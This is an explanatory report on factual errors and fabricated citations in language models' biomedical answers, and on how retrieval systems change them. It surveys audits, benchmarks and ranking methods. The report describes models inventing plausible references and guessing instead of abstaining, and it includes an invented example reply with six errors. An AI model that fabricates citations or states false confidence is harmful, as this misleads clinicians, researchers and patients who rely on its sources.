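# Factual errors in language models' answers to biomedical questions, and how retrieval changes them

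## How language models answer biomedical questions, with and without retrieval

A large language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time, choosing each piece by probabilities learned from a large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and researchers, clinicians and patients ask them biomedical questions, such as what a gene does, how a drug works or which papers report a finding. Many of the answers are correct, but others contain errors, which range from naming the wrong chromosome to citing a journal article that does not exist.

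Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a widely used remedy for factual errors. A RAG system searches a collection of documents and gives the model the passages it finds before the model writes its answer. The collection might hold abstracts from PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical papers, or entries from a curated database, a structured collection of facts that experts maintain. Commercial products take a similar approach. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare*, a version of the chatbot for clinicians, administrators and researchers, draws on peer-reviewed studies and clinical guidelines and cites sources in its clinical answers.

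### Answering from memory

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Training automatically adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. This reduces the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The value of −log p is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01.

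The model uses the same calculation to answer a question. It takes in the question, computes probabilities for the first token of the reply, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Below, "answering from memory" means answering without a search, so that everything in the reply comes from the question and the model's weights. No step checks whether the reply is true. The model produces the true sentence "BRCA1 lies on chromosome 17" instead of the fluent but false "BRCA1 lies on chromosome 11" only if training made the true one more likely.

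It is tempting to blame false answers on false training text, and some of them do start there. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that a model trained this way should be expected to make errors even if every sentence it learned from were true. Their argument compares writing with an easier task, which is looking at a statement and deciding whether it is valid. If a model cannot separate valid statements from invalid ones, it will also produce invalid ones, at a rate of roughly twice its error rate on the easier task or more. (The proof assumes that the model's probabilities fit its training text reasonably well, which ordinary training encourages.)

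How hard that easier task is depends on whether the facts follow a pattern. Spelling follows patterns, and models rarely misspell words. Birthdays follow no pattern, so knowing a thousand other people's birthdays doesn't help a model pick the one right date out of 365 for someone new. Many biomedical facts are like birthdays. A gene's position on a chromosome can't be worked out from its name, nor a paper's PubMed number from its title.

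Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error rate for such arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only this first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's statistical estimate that the share of things seen only once in a sample is a good guide to the share not yet seen at all.

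The bound does not explain why models invent references. Kalai and Vempala (2023), who introduced it in the earlier paper *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, noted that publications tend to appear more than once in training text, so the argument gives no statistical reason for a model to make them up. There must be another cause, and one candidate is crowding inside the model.

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) describes the crowding in terms of signal and noise. A model has to store more facts than it has separate directions in its internal space, so the facts overlap, and recalling one also picks up interference, or noise, from the others. A fact's signal grows with how often the fact occurred in training. The noise shrinks as the model gets bigger, roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of dimensions available for facts, so a model with four times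 the dimensions has about half the noise. Recall works when the signal is above the noise. When it isn't, the model still has to produce a token, and on this account one would expect something typical of related facts, such as a surname from the right field, a believable year or a real journal. Smith and colleagues present this account as a motivation for the curve they fit to their data, not a derivation of it.

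Most signals would be weak, because training text covers some facts far more than others. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) describe the text as following a steep power law, in which most pieces of knowledge appear rarely. For example, there are thousands of papers on a much-studied cancer gene but only a handful on many other genes.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguish facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but cannot recall when asked. To test storage, they give the model the original Wikipedia text up to just before the fact and check whether it can supply the fact, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question placed there. To test recall, they ask about the same fact without that text, using four questions that run in both directions. In their example,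 a model may name the Boardwalk club when asked where Oasis played its first gig, but fail to name Oasis when asked which band played its first gig at the club. The biomedical equivalent would be a model that can say which disease a gene causes but cannot name the gene when asked about the disease.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess rather than answer "I don't know" because most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, reward guessing. These benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right would average 0.3 points by guessing and zero by abstaining, so developers who tune for high scores also encourage guessing. If benchmarks deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and abstaining would score higher.

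There is also a plainer limit. The weights stop changing when training stops, so a guideline revised a month later is not in them.

### Retrieval, step by step

The term "retrieval-augmented generation" comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), whose system combined two kinds of memory, the model's weights and a searchable index of Wikipedia. People can inspect the index, and engineers can replace it with a newer one without retraining the model. Lewis and colleagues trained their search component and text generator together. The biomedical systems described below mostly connect ready-made components through the prompt, the text the model receives before it starts to write.

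A retrieval system's builders first decide how to split documents into passages. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. For their MedRAG toolkit, described in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024) cut 18 medical textbooks into about 126,000 snippets but kept each of 23.9 million PubMed abstracts as a single passage. Short passages match a question more precisely but lose the surrounding context. Abstracts leave out most of the paper, so an index of abstracts cannot return a dose or subgroup result that appears only in the full text.

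The system then indexes the passages, before any question arrives, so that it can search them quickly. For keyword search, it builds an inverted index, which lists the passages that contain each word, like the index at the back of a book. For search by meaning, it converts each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and stores the vectors.

**Ranking by keywords.** The standard keyword method is BM25. It gives a passage points for each word that it shares with the question and adds the points up. In one common form, the points for a single word are:

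points = rarity × tf / (tf + k₁ × (1 − b + b × length / average length))

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the passage. Rarity is high for words that few passages contain, so "clopidogrel" counts for far more than "patient". According to the textbook page *Okapi BM25* (2008), the tuning constant k₁ controls how much repetition adds, and b controls how strongly the formula corrects for long passages. Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, set k₁ to 0.9 and b to 0.4. With those settings and a passage of average length, one occurrence of a word gives 53% of the maximum score for that word, three give 77%, and ten give 92%, so further repetition adds little.

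BM25 is good at matching exact strings such as gene symbols, but it does not recognize synonyms. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Biomedicine* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "cancer" and "neoplasm". If a question uses one of these words and a passage uses only the other, the word adds nothing to the passage's score.

**Ranking by learned similarity.** A retrieval system can also learn from examples which texts belong together. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained *MedCPT* on three years of PubMed search logs, treating a query and an article the user clicked on as a match. This gave them 255 million pairs. One network turns queries into vectors, and a second turns titles and abstracts into vectors. The relevance score is the inner product of the two vectors, calculated by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. For each batch of pairs, training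 raised a query's score with its own clicked article and lowered its scores with the other articles in the batch.

The article vectors don't depend on the question, so a system can compute millions of them in advance. MedCPT also has a slower second stage, a re-ranker, which processes the question and one article together and can therefore use the relationships between their words. Running the re-ranker on all of PubMed for every question would take far too long, so it only re-sorts the articles ranked highest by the first stage.

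Learned similarity has the opposite weakness to BM25's. Jin and colleagues point out that a search for the gene MAP3K3 also returns articles that mention only MAP3K7. MedCPT represents the two names similarly, but they are different genes, and a passage about the wrong one may look convincing in a prompt. MedCPT was also trained on clicks, which show that an article looked relevant to the person searching, not that its findings were right.

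**Merging the two rankings.** Since the two methods fail in different places, many systems run both. Their scores are on unrelated scales and cannot simply be added. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, got round this by discarding the scores and keeping only the positions:

score = sum of 1 / (60 + rank), taken over all the rankings

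A passage that BM25 ranks first and MedCPT ranks third scores 1/61 + 1/63 = 0.0323. A passage ranked tenth by both scores 2/70 = 0.0286, while one ranked first by one method and missing from the other's list scores only 1/61 = 0.0164. A passage that both methods rank moderately well can therefore outscore one that only a single method ranks first. This happens because 60 is added to each rank, which shrinks the gap between first and second place from a factor of two to under 2%. Cormack and colleagues chose 60 in a pilot test and reported that the exact value was not critical.

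Some systems use the methods in sequence instead. Stuhlmann, Saxer and Fürst (2025), in *Efficient and Reproducible Biomedical Question Answering using Retrieval Augmented Generation*, used BM25 to select a few dozen candidates from 24 million PubMed entries, then ordered them with MedCPT's re-ranker.

The system pastes the top passages into the prompt, before the question. The number of passages is a design choice. Nourbakhsh and colleagues used five, and MedRAG uses 32 by default. The prompt usually includes instructions as well. Stuhlmann and colleagues told the model to use only the documents provided and to list the PubMed number of every document it based its answer on.

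**Writing and citing.** The model then writes its answer token by token, as it does without retrieval. Because the retrieved passages are now part of the text from which it computes its probabilities, statements in them become much more likely to appear in the answer. The model's weights still influence the answer, however, and the instruction to use only the documents also works by shifting probabilities, so the model can still add information from elsewhere. It generates citations the same way. If all goes well, it copies a PubMed number from the prompt, but nothing ensures that it does.

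Some systems use agentic search, which repeats the whole cycle using the same parts. The model plans several searches, reads the results and searches again.

### Six kinds of error in one answer

"Hallucination" is the usual word for what goes wrong, but people use it for different things. Kalai and colleagues mean plausible falsehoods, and they mention a common alternative definition under which a hallucination is any output without a basis in the training data or the prompt. For biomedical answers it helps to be more specific. Suppose someone asks how the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel works and what its main risks are, and gets this invented reply:

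> (1) The liver enzyme CYP2C19 converts clopidogrel into its active form. (2) The active form acts on platelets, which makes clots less likely. (3) The effect wears off within hours of the last dose. (4) People with two non-working copies of the CYP2C19 gene produce less of the active form, as Hartwell and Oduya reported in *Platelet Genomics Quarterly* in 2016. (5) The stomach drug omeprazole also weakens the effect, as the CURE trial showed in 2001. (6) Genetic testing before treatment is certain to prevent heart attacks.

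Sentence 1 is fine. The rest of the reply contains six different errors.

| Kind of error | Where | What is wrong | What is still in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise mechanism | Sentence 2 | It skips the step that explains the effect: the active form blocks P2Y12, the receptor through which the molecule ADP activates platelets | The sentence is true |
| False fact | Sentence 3 | Each blocked platelet stays blocked for life, so the effect takes days to fade | There is no bad citation |
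| Fabricated reference | Sentence 4 | The article, its authors and the journal are inventions | The statement about the gene is true |
| Unsupported citation | Sentence 5 | CURE compared clopidogrel with placebo in patients taking aspirin, and did not test omeprazole | The trial is real, and omeprazole does weaken the drug |
| Misplaced confidence | Sentence 6 | Trials have not settled how much testing helps, so "certain" is unwarranted | Testing may well help some patients |
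| Omission | Nowhere | The reply never mentions bleeding, the drug's main risk | Leaving it out makes no other sentence false |

The last column shows that the errors are independent of each other. An editor could replace the Hartwell and Oduya reference with a genuine paper on the same point, and the other five errors would remain. Correcting "hours" to "days" would not fix either citation. A false statement can also have a real citation that fully supports it, if the cited paper was wrong.

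Little can be inferred about the other kinds of error from a measurement of one. A program that checks whether every reference exists would catch sentence 4 and pass sentence 5. A fact-checker who ignored the references would pass both. Someone scoring factuality, meaning whether the statements are true, could give this reply a decent mark, while someone scoring completeness, meaning whether it contains what an adequate answer needs, should fail it for leaving out bleeding. Judging confidence properly takes many answers, because it requires measuring calibration, which is whether the claims that a model labels as 90% certain are right about 90% of the time.

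Retrieval adds passages to the prompt, so an answer can be judged on whether it is faithful to those passages as well as whether it is true. If a passage is outdated, a model that repeats it gives a faithful but false answer, and a model that overrides it with correct information from memory gives a true but unfaithful one.

### The argument for retrieval

Supporters of biomedical RAG give fairly consistent reasons for using it. He et al. list its promised benefits as current knowledge, greater accuracy, fewer hallucinations, and answers that cite their sources. Xiong et al. add that a model might be better used in medicine as a reasoning engine than as a store of facts. The full argument rests on five premises.

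1. **The errors come from information that the model lacks or recalls badly.** Sentence 3 would be an example, if the model had never stored how long clopidogrel's effect lasts or could not bring it up. The premise fits less easily with an error such as the word "certain" in sentence 6, which might come from a habit of phrasing.

2. **The literature holds the correct information.** Somewhere in the collection, a passage has to state the answer, and state it correctly. For clopidogrel that is easy to believe. For a gene with three papers to its name, it is more of an assumption.

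3. **The search returns it.** The right passage has to be among the five or 32 that reach the prompt, ahead of millions of others, including those about similarly named genes.

4. **The model uses it.** With the passage in front of it, the model has to write an answer that agrees with the passage, even where its weights favour something else, and has to ignore any unhelpful passages that came along.

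5. **The citations let a reader verify the answer.** Each citation has to lead to a real source that backs the sentence it is attached to, and the reader has to be able to open that source and follow it.

If the first four hold, the answer is right. Each depends on the one before it, so small weaknesses compound. In an invented example, the collection holds the answer to 95 questions in 100, the search finds it for 80% of those, and the model uses what was found 90% of the time. Retrieval then provides the right answer to about 68 questions. For the other 32, the model relies on its memory or on the wrong passages, and it may still get some of them right.

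The fifth premise is a safeguard for when one of the others fails, since a reader who can check sentence 3 against a good source will find the mistake. It also requires the most from people, because a citation protects only readers who check it.

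## References that do not exist

### What counts as fabricated

The article by Hartwell and Oduya cited in the clopidogrel reply is a fabricated reference, a citation to a publication that does not exist. Readers therefore cannot use it to check the sentence about the CYP2C19 gene.

Models also make errors in references to real papers, and studies differ on whether to count those errors as fabrication. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, separate the two. They call a reference fabricated if its title matches nothing in the publication indexes PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. They call it a partial match if the title belongs to a real paper but no identifier in the reference, such as a PubMed number or a DOI (the permanent code that publishers assign to an article), leads to that paper. For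 example, one model gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study of fat tissue with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. A reference is verifiable if the title is real and at least one identifier leads to the right paper, even if the authors, journal or year are wrong.

A reader can get past a partial match by searching for the title, but this does not work for a fabricated reference. Some references fall between the two. In a *Nature* news feature, *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) describe a dentistry paper that cited the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac. The cited title resembled that of a preprint Cabanac had posted in 2021, but the reference gave the journal as *Nature*, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. A co-author of the dentistry paper said that a language model had suggested the reference. A checker could classify it as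 "fabricated" or "garbled", depending on how closely the titles have to match.

### Why models invent references

Naddaf and Quill also examine an invented reference to an article on single-session mental-health treatments in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. The first listed author has published on the subject and has written papers with the other two. The volume number fits the year, the page range fits the volume, and the DOI begins the same way as the journal's real DOIs.

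The authors, title, journal and year in a reference all follow patterns that a model can easily continue. It tends to put together surnames that often appear together in its training text, and to match a topic with journals that cover it. But a model cannot infer from these patterns whether a journal published a particular combination of authors, title and year. It has to have memorised that record, and most papers appear too rarely in the training text for that.

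Some evidence for this comes from Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, who asked 13 models from late 2024 and 2025 for references in 40 fields of computer science. They repeated each request several times and calculated how stable the titles were:

stability = 1 − (number of different titles / total number of references)

A model that never repeats a title scores 0. GPT-5 scored 0.51 for real titles and 0.04 for fabricated ones, and real titles scored higher in all 13 models. The real titles that came up most often belonged to the best-known papers in each field. This fits the signal-and-noise account of Smith and colleagues, in which a model recalls what its training text repeated often and otherwise produces something typical of related facts. The model can therefore recall a memorised title in run after run, but has to generate an invented one anew each time.

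References with later publication dates were also fabricated more often. Of the references that the models dated to 2000, 28% were fabricated, compared with 99% of those dated to 2025. Recent papers have had less time to be mentioned elsewhere, and some appeared after the models' training had ended. Models also fabricate a larger share of their references on obscure topics. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o fabricated 28–29% of its references on less visible conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder, but 6% on major depression.

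A model can also get only part of a reference right. In Topaz and colleagues' test, 97% of the verifiable references had the right journal and 96% had the right year, but only 52% had the right list of authors. Typically the model named the first author correctly and made up the others. One likely reason is that other papers mostly refer to a study by its first author and year, so the remaining names appear in far less text.

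This matters mainly because models seldom leave a blank when they have no record to recall. That is to be expected if, as Kalai and colleagues argue, developers' benchmarks reward guessing over abstention. Users can also encourage guessing, as Xu and colleagues did by asking for an exact number of references and ruling out both empty lists and apologies. A model that could recall only eight suitable papers when asked for ten would have to invent two or add irrelevant ones.

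### How often models invent references without a search

Walters and Wilder (2023) had ChatGPT write short literature reviews for their study *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's did not exist. Both models are long out of date.

The range has not narrowed much since. In *GhostCite*, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest fabrication rate, at 14% of its references, and Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B had the highest, at 95%. The rate was 22% for Claude Sonnet 4, 51% for GPT-5 and 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Xu and colleagues counted a reference as fabricated if they could find no sufficiently similar title in bibliographic databases or on the web. They checked 400 of these by hand and confirmed the classification for 392. The rates also depended heavily on the field, averaging 29% in computational linguistics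 and 80% in digital libraries. Every field was part of computer science, so the figures provide little direct evidence about biomedicine.

Topaz and colleagues ran a biomedical test that included newer models. They took 69 passages from published papers, removed one reference from each and asked 26 models, released between March 2023 and May 2026, to supply it in full without web search. Of 24,518 responses, 55% were fabricated, 31% were verifiable and 12% were partial matches. The models declined to answer under 2% of the time. The five models released in 2026 did better as a group, with 35% of their responses fabricated and 32% correct in every field the team checked.

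Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest share of references with every field correct, at 55%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 48%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a verifiable paper about as often as Opus 4.6 did (77% against 78%), but it got every field right in only 20% of its responses, mainly because it invented co-authors.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10%, but it declined 52% of the requests. When it did answer, it invented 21% of its references, so the 10% understates the chance that a reference from this model is fake. Declining may well be the better behaviour, because a fake reference can mislead a researcher, while a refusal is only inconvenient. At the other end, the small model Ministral 3B had a fabrication rate of 98% and produced no verifiable references. Among each developer's models, the smallest one tested produced the fewest verifiable references.

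In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that the team removed was itself a fabrication that had appeared in print. This may have pushed the rates up, because the models had no real original to reproduce and had to supply some other real paper that fitted. They rarely reproduced the published fake, and the titles they gave bore little resemblance to it, which suggests that they were making up new references rather than repeating ones from their training data.

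Other set-ups give much lower figures. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, the default consumer version of the chatbot answered questions based on orthopaedic guidelines, and 195 of its 2,736 references (7%) were fabricated. Fewer than half of all the references were correct in every detail. The topic is well documented, which probably helped, and the chatbot may have searched the web for some answers. *GhostCite* reports a rate of 51% for GPT-5, and a gap this large is a good reason not to quote any single number as a model's fabrication rate.

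### Fabricated references in published papers

Some of these references end up in journals. *Fabricated citations*, a May 2026 letter in *The Lancet* by Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, is the largest check of individual references in biomedicine. The team scanned 2.5 million open-access papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026 in PubMed Central, a full-text archive. The papers contained 125.6 million references, and the team checked only the 97.1 million that had a PubMed number.

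Their software looked up each number and compared its record with the reference printed in the citing paper. A filter removed mismatches caused by text extraction. A language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then screened out references that were merely sloppy, such as one that shortened the long title of a real paper to "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID". The software searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A reference counted as fabricated if its title was in none of them, and as a reference error if the title was found but belonged to a different number.

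Three reviewers then judged a sample of 500 entries without seeing the system's labels. Their judgments put the system's precision, the share of references labelled as fabricated that really were, at 91%. The team did not measure recall, the share of all fabricated references that the system detected.

The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about one in every 24,000 references checked. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 the figure was one paper in 458, and in early 2026 (the audit covered about seven weeks of that year) it was one in 277. Most of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. But in one 2025 paper on urinary-diversion surgery, 18 of the 30 references the team checked were fabricated, each fitted to the paper's narrow topic and attributed to real urologists.

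The timing of the rise in fake references is consistent with language models being a cause, but the audit did not examine how people wrote the references. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that the steep rise began around mid-2024. The audit team expected papers written with the new chatbots to begin reaching PubMed Central around then, after the usual 100 to 200 days between submission and publication. The team also mentions other possible explanations, including deliberate misconduct, changes in journal indexing and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. For example, two authors were behind 11 papers in one surgical journal that together contained 15 fabricated references. These explanations overlap, since a paper mill may well use a language model.

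Untraceable references also appeared well before ChatGPT. Xu and colleagues checked 56,381 computer-science papers and found that each year from 2020 to 2024, between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers had at least one invalid reference. The share rose to 1.61% in 2025. Some invalid references had innocent causes. For example, sixteen papers cited a well-known machine-learning article under the same wrong title, an error that Xu and colleagues traced to the "cite" button on a website.

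Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, start from this background rate. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, the preprint servers arXiv and bioRxiv, and the social-science repository SSRN. They measured the share of titles that match no known publication, treated the level before language models became common as ordinary error, and attributed the excess to hallucination. They did not try to decide which individual references a model had invented.

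By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central (about one in 370), 0.21% in bioRxiv, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN. If the trend held to the end of the year, the four collections would have gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. Zhao and colleagues also offer more direct evidence that AI is involved. On arXiv, papers whose wording shows stronger signs of AI-assisted writing contain more unmatched references. This doesn't show whether AI produced any particular reference, but it makes it hard to attribute the whole rise to indexing or human carelessness.

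In both studies, the steepest growth began in mid-2024, but their estimates of the size of the problem differ. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 hallucinated references in PubMed Central in August 2025 alone, twice as many as the *Lancet* audit found in more than three years. Even the audit's late-2025 rate implies only about one fabricated reference in 7,700, about a twentieth of the rate of one in 370.

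Much of the gap probably comes from the *Lancet* audit's restriction to references with a PubMed number. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed number, so the audit could catch a fake only if it carried a number that belonged to something else. The *Lancet* count is therefore best treated as a minimum. The method of Zhao and colleagues overcounts if anything besides AI has made titles harder to match since 2022, such as a growing habit of citing obscure sources, but they consider their figure conservative because their matching tolerates misspellings and odd formatting.

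Naddaf and Quill report a third estimate, from *Nature*'s news team. The team used a commercial checking tool to rank more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their references looked, then examined the top 100 by hand. In 65 of them, at least one reference cited a publication that does not exist. The references in another 22 turned out to be fine, which shows that these tools still need substantial manual checking. Scaled up to the roughly seven million scholarly publications from 2025, the result suggests that more than 110,000 contain invalid references.

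Peer review removes few nonexistent references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions and found that 85% of those references remained.

### What retrieval changes

OpenScholar, a system for answering questions about scientific literature, is the clearest demonstration that retrieval can eliminate fabricated references. Asai, He and colleagues (2024) described it in a preprint, and *Nature* published the study in February 2026.

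OpenScholar searches a store of 45 million open-access papers, split into 234 million passages of up to 250 words. The tests used an earlier version of the store that stopped at January 2023. For each question, a retriever picks the 100 passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. The system adds results from a keyword search of Semantic Scholar, a large index of papers, and from a web search limited to academic sites. A re-ranker like MedCPT's then sorts all the results. It keeps at most three passages from any one paper and favours papers with many citations. Five or ten passages go into the prompt.

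In the next step, a self-feedback loop, the model writes a draft with numbered citations to the passages, then up to three comments on what the draft lacks. If a comment is about missing content, the model also writes a new search query, and the system fetches more passages. The model revises the draft in response to each comment in turn. Finally, it looks for claims that still need a citation and attaches a suitable retrieved passage to each.

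To test the system, Asai and colleagues built ScholarQABench, a benchmark with 2,967 expert-written questions in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine, and 208 long answers also written by experts. It scores answers on correctness and citations. To compare rates of fabricated references, the researchers had GPT-4o (the May 2024 version) and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 answer questions without retrieval and list the titles of the papers they relied on. They then checked whether those titles existed. OpenScholar-8B is the smaller Llama model with further training, connected to the retrieval system.

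| Model | Fabricated titles, computer science | Fabricated titles, biomedicine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.1% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.1% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.7% | 94.8% |
| OpenScholar-8B | 0% | 0% |

In biomedicine, GPT-4o listed about five papers per answer, and nearly all of them were inventions. (The range of 78–90% for GPT-4o, which appears in the preprint's abstract and in Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), the press release, is lower than the preprint's own figure for biomedicine.)

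OpenScholar's zero is due more to its design than to what the model knows. The model cites a paper by writing a number instead of a full reference, and each number refers to a passage from a paper the system has already found. The model can choose the wrong passage, but it can't cite a paper that doesn't exist as long as it uses only those numbers. The citations it adds at the end also come from the retrieved set.

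The quality of OpenScholar's citations depends partly on its re-ranker and feedback loop. ScholarQABench scores citations out of 100, combining the share of statements that have adequate support with the share of citations that provide it. On computer-science questions, removing the re-ranker cut OpenScholar-8B's score from 47.9 to 28.2. Removing the feedback loop made little difference to OpenScholar-8B but lowered the score of the version that runs on GPT-4o by 8.5 points. When scientists compared the systems' answers with answers written by experts, they preferred the GPT-4o version's answers 70% of the time, OpenScholar-8B's 51%, and those of GPT-4o without retrieval 32%.

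The models in the table date from 2024. In *Zero hallucinated citations*, Koellinger and Ugot ran newer ones without retrieval on 100 of the benchmark's biomedical and neuroscience questions, and report that 59% of the papers GPT-5.2 cited and 62% of those Claude Opus 4.6 cited did not exist. Their company has an interest in the result because it makes SciWeave, the retrieval tool that had no nonexistent citations in the same comparison. The figure for Opus 4.6 is hard to reconcile with the independent test by Topaz and colleagues, in which the same model gave a verifiable reference 78% of the time and so can have invented at most 22%. But the tasks were different, and a model is more likely to run out of papers it can recall when it writes a long answer with seven references than when it is asked for one reference.

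Commercial tools that search medical literature also do well in small tests. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, which compared answers to questions about a birth defect of the penis, reviewers could verify all 47 references from OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering service. They classed 13 of DeepSeek's 39 references and 5 of ChatGPT-4o's 33 as fabricated. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, OpenEvidence was the only chat tool without fabricated references. The authors suspect that it takes its citations from an existing search system, but the company has not disclosed how it works.

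General-purpose chatbots with web search still invent some of their sources. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten such systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic cited. If an address was dead and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it, they concluded it had probably never existed. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses fell into this group, though some may have been real pages that the archive missed. A dead link can also accompany a real paper, since an address is only part of a reference.

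More searching did not reliably lower the invention rate. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 4.8% with ordinary search and 13.3% as a "deep research" agent, which runs many searches and writes a long report. OpenAI's deep research agent had a rate of 3.5%, and most of its dead links led to pages that had once existed. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may be limited to citing pages it has visited, though they could not inspect either system to confirm this.

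Xu and colleagues found no consistent effect from search. With search and step-by-step reasoning on, the fabrication rate fell for seven of their 13 models, mostly by less than a percentage point, and rose for the other six. The rate for Baidu's ERNIE-4.5 fell from 76% to 68%, while GPT-5's rose from 43% to 59%. The average rose from 53% to 55%. But the researchers used settings in a third-party service that may not have activated the developers' own search tools, so this is weak evidence against retrieval.

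In all these systems, the model may still write the reference itself. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) points out that connecting a model to a database is not enough, because the model can corrupt or invent details while it processes the search results. Topaz and colleagues therefore recommend that the retrieval system, rather than the model, supply the complete record. Software can also check each reference afterwards. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of cited links that were dead fell to under 1%.

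The model may also add references that no search returned. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* tested several tools on cardiology topics and found no fabricated references in lists of up to ten. When the researchers asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 fabricated ten references, 17% of the total. All ten came after the eleventh place in a list, and nine were on a broad, emerging topic for which the researchers had requested 22 articles. The study does not establish why, but the pattern is what one would expect if the search returned too few real papers and the model made up the rest.

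## Real references that do not support the claim

In interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, physicians in the United States and the Netherlands said that checking a model's references gave them a sense of security. One used the search tool Perplexity because it shows its sources. *Generating Medical Errors*, an article from Stanford's institute for AI (HAI), also presents references as a way for doctors and patients to verify answers and guard against hallucinations. Retrieval can ensure that the references exist, but a reader who relies on them also assumes that they support the answer.

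Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, break the assumption into three questions, which can be called existence, support and adequacy: whether the source exists, whether it supports this particular claim, and whether it is good enough evidence for the reader's situation and purpose.

In the clopidogrel reply, the article by Hartwell and Oduya does not exist. The CURE trial exists but does not support the claim, because it did not test omeprazole. If the reply had instead cited a real laboratory study in which omeprazole weakened clopidogrel's effect on the platelets of ten healthy volunteers, that study would have supported the claim. But a cardiologist deciding whether to take a heart patient off omeprazole would want evidence from patients.

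Many audits check only whether the references exist. In the orthopaedic test of ChatGPT-5, 49% of references were correct in every detail. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* calls this figure an upper bound on their reliability, since a correctly written reference can lead to an irrelevant study.

### How SourceCheckup measures support

SourceCheckup is an automated pipeline for testing whether the sources cited in a medical answer support its statements. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced it in a preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, which describes the pipeline's four steps and reports tests of five models in January 2024. The final version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature Communications* in April 2025 and covers seven models.

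The team downloaded 400 pages from each of the Mayo Clinic's patient website, the physicians' reference UpToDate, and r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. GPT-4 wrote one question from each page. Because the questions were new, the models were less likely to have seen them in training. A doctor reviewed 100 of the questions and found that all fitted their page and had an answer.

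Each of the five models answered in two or three sentences and gave web addresses for its sources. One was GPT-4 with Bing search. The other four (GPT-4 without search, Claude 2.1, Mistral Medium and Gemini Pro) had to produce the addresses from memory.

GPT-4 then split each answer into statements that someone could check separately. For example, one answer said that 28.4% of men and 1.2% of women with a certain genetic make-up develop disease from iron overload. GPT-4 split this into one statement about men and one about women, so a source that gives only the figure for men would support only the first.

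Software downloaded the text at each cited address, and GPT-4 judged whether it backed each statement in the answer. An answer with six statements and two sources needed 12 comparisons. A statement passed if at least one source in the answer backed it. Wu and colleagues checked all the pairs because models place their links inconsistently, some after each statement and some in a list at the end. This rule is generous because a statement with the wrong link beside it still passes if another link in the same answer backs it.

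The pipeline produces three scores:

URL validity = working addresses / all addresses

statement-level support = statements backed by at least one source / all statements

response-level support = answers with every statement backed / all answers

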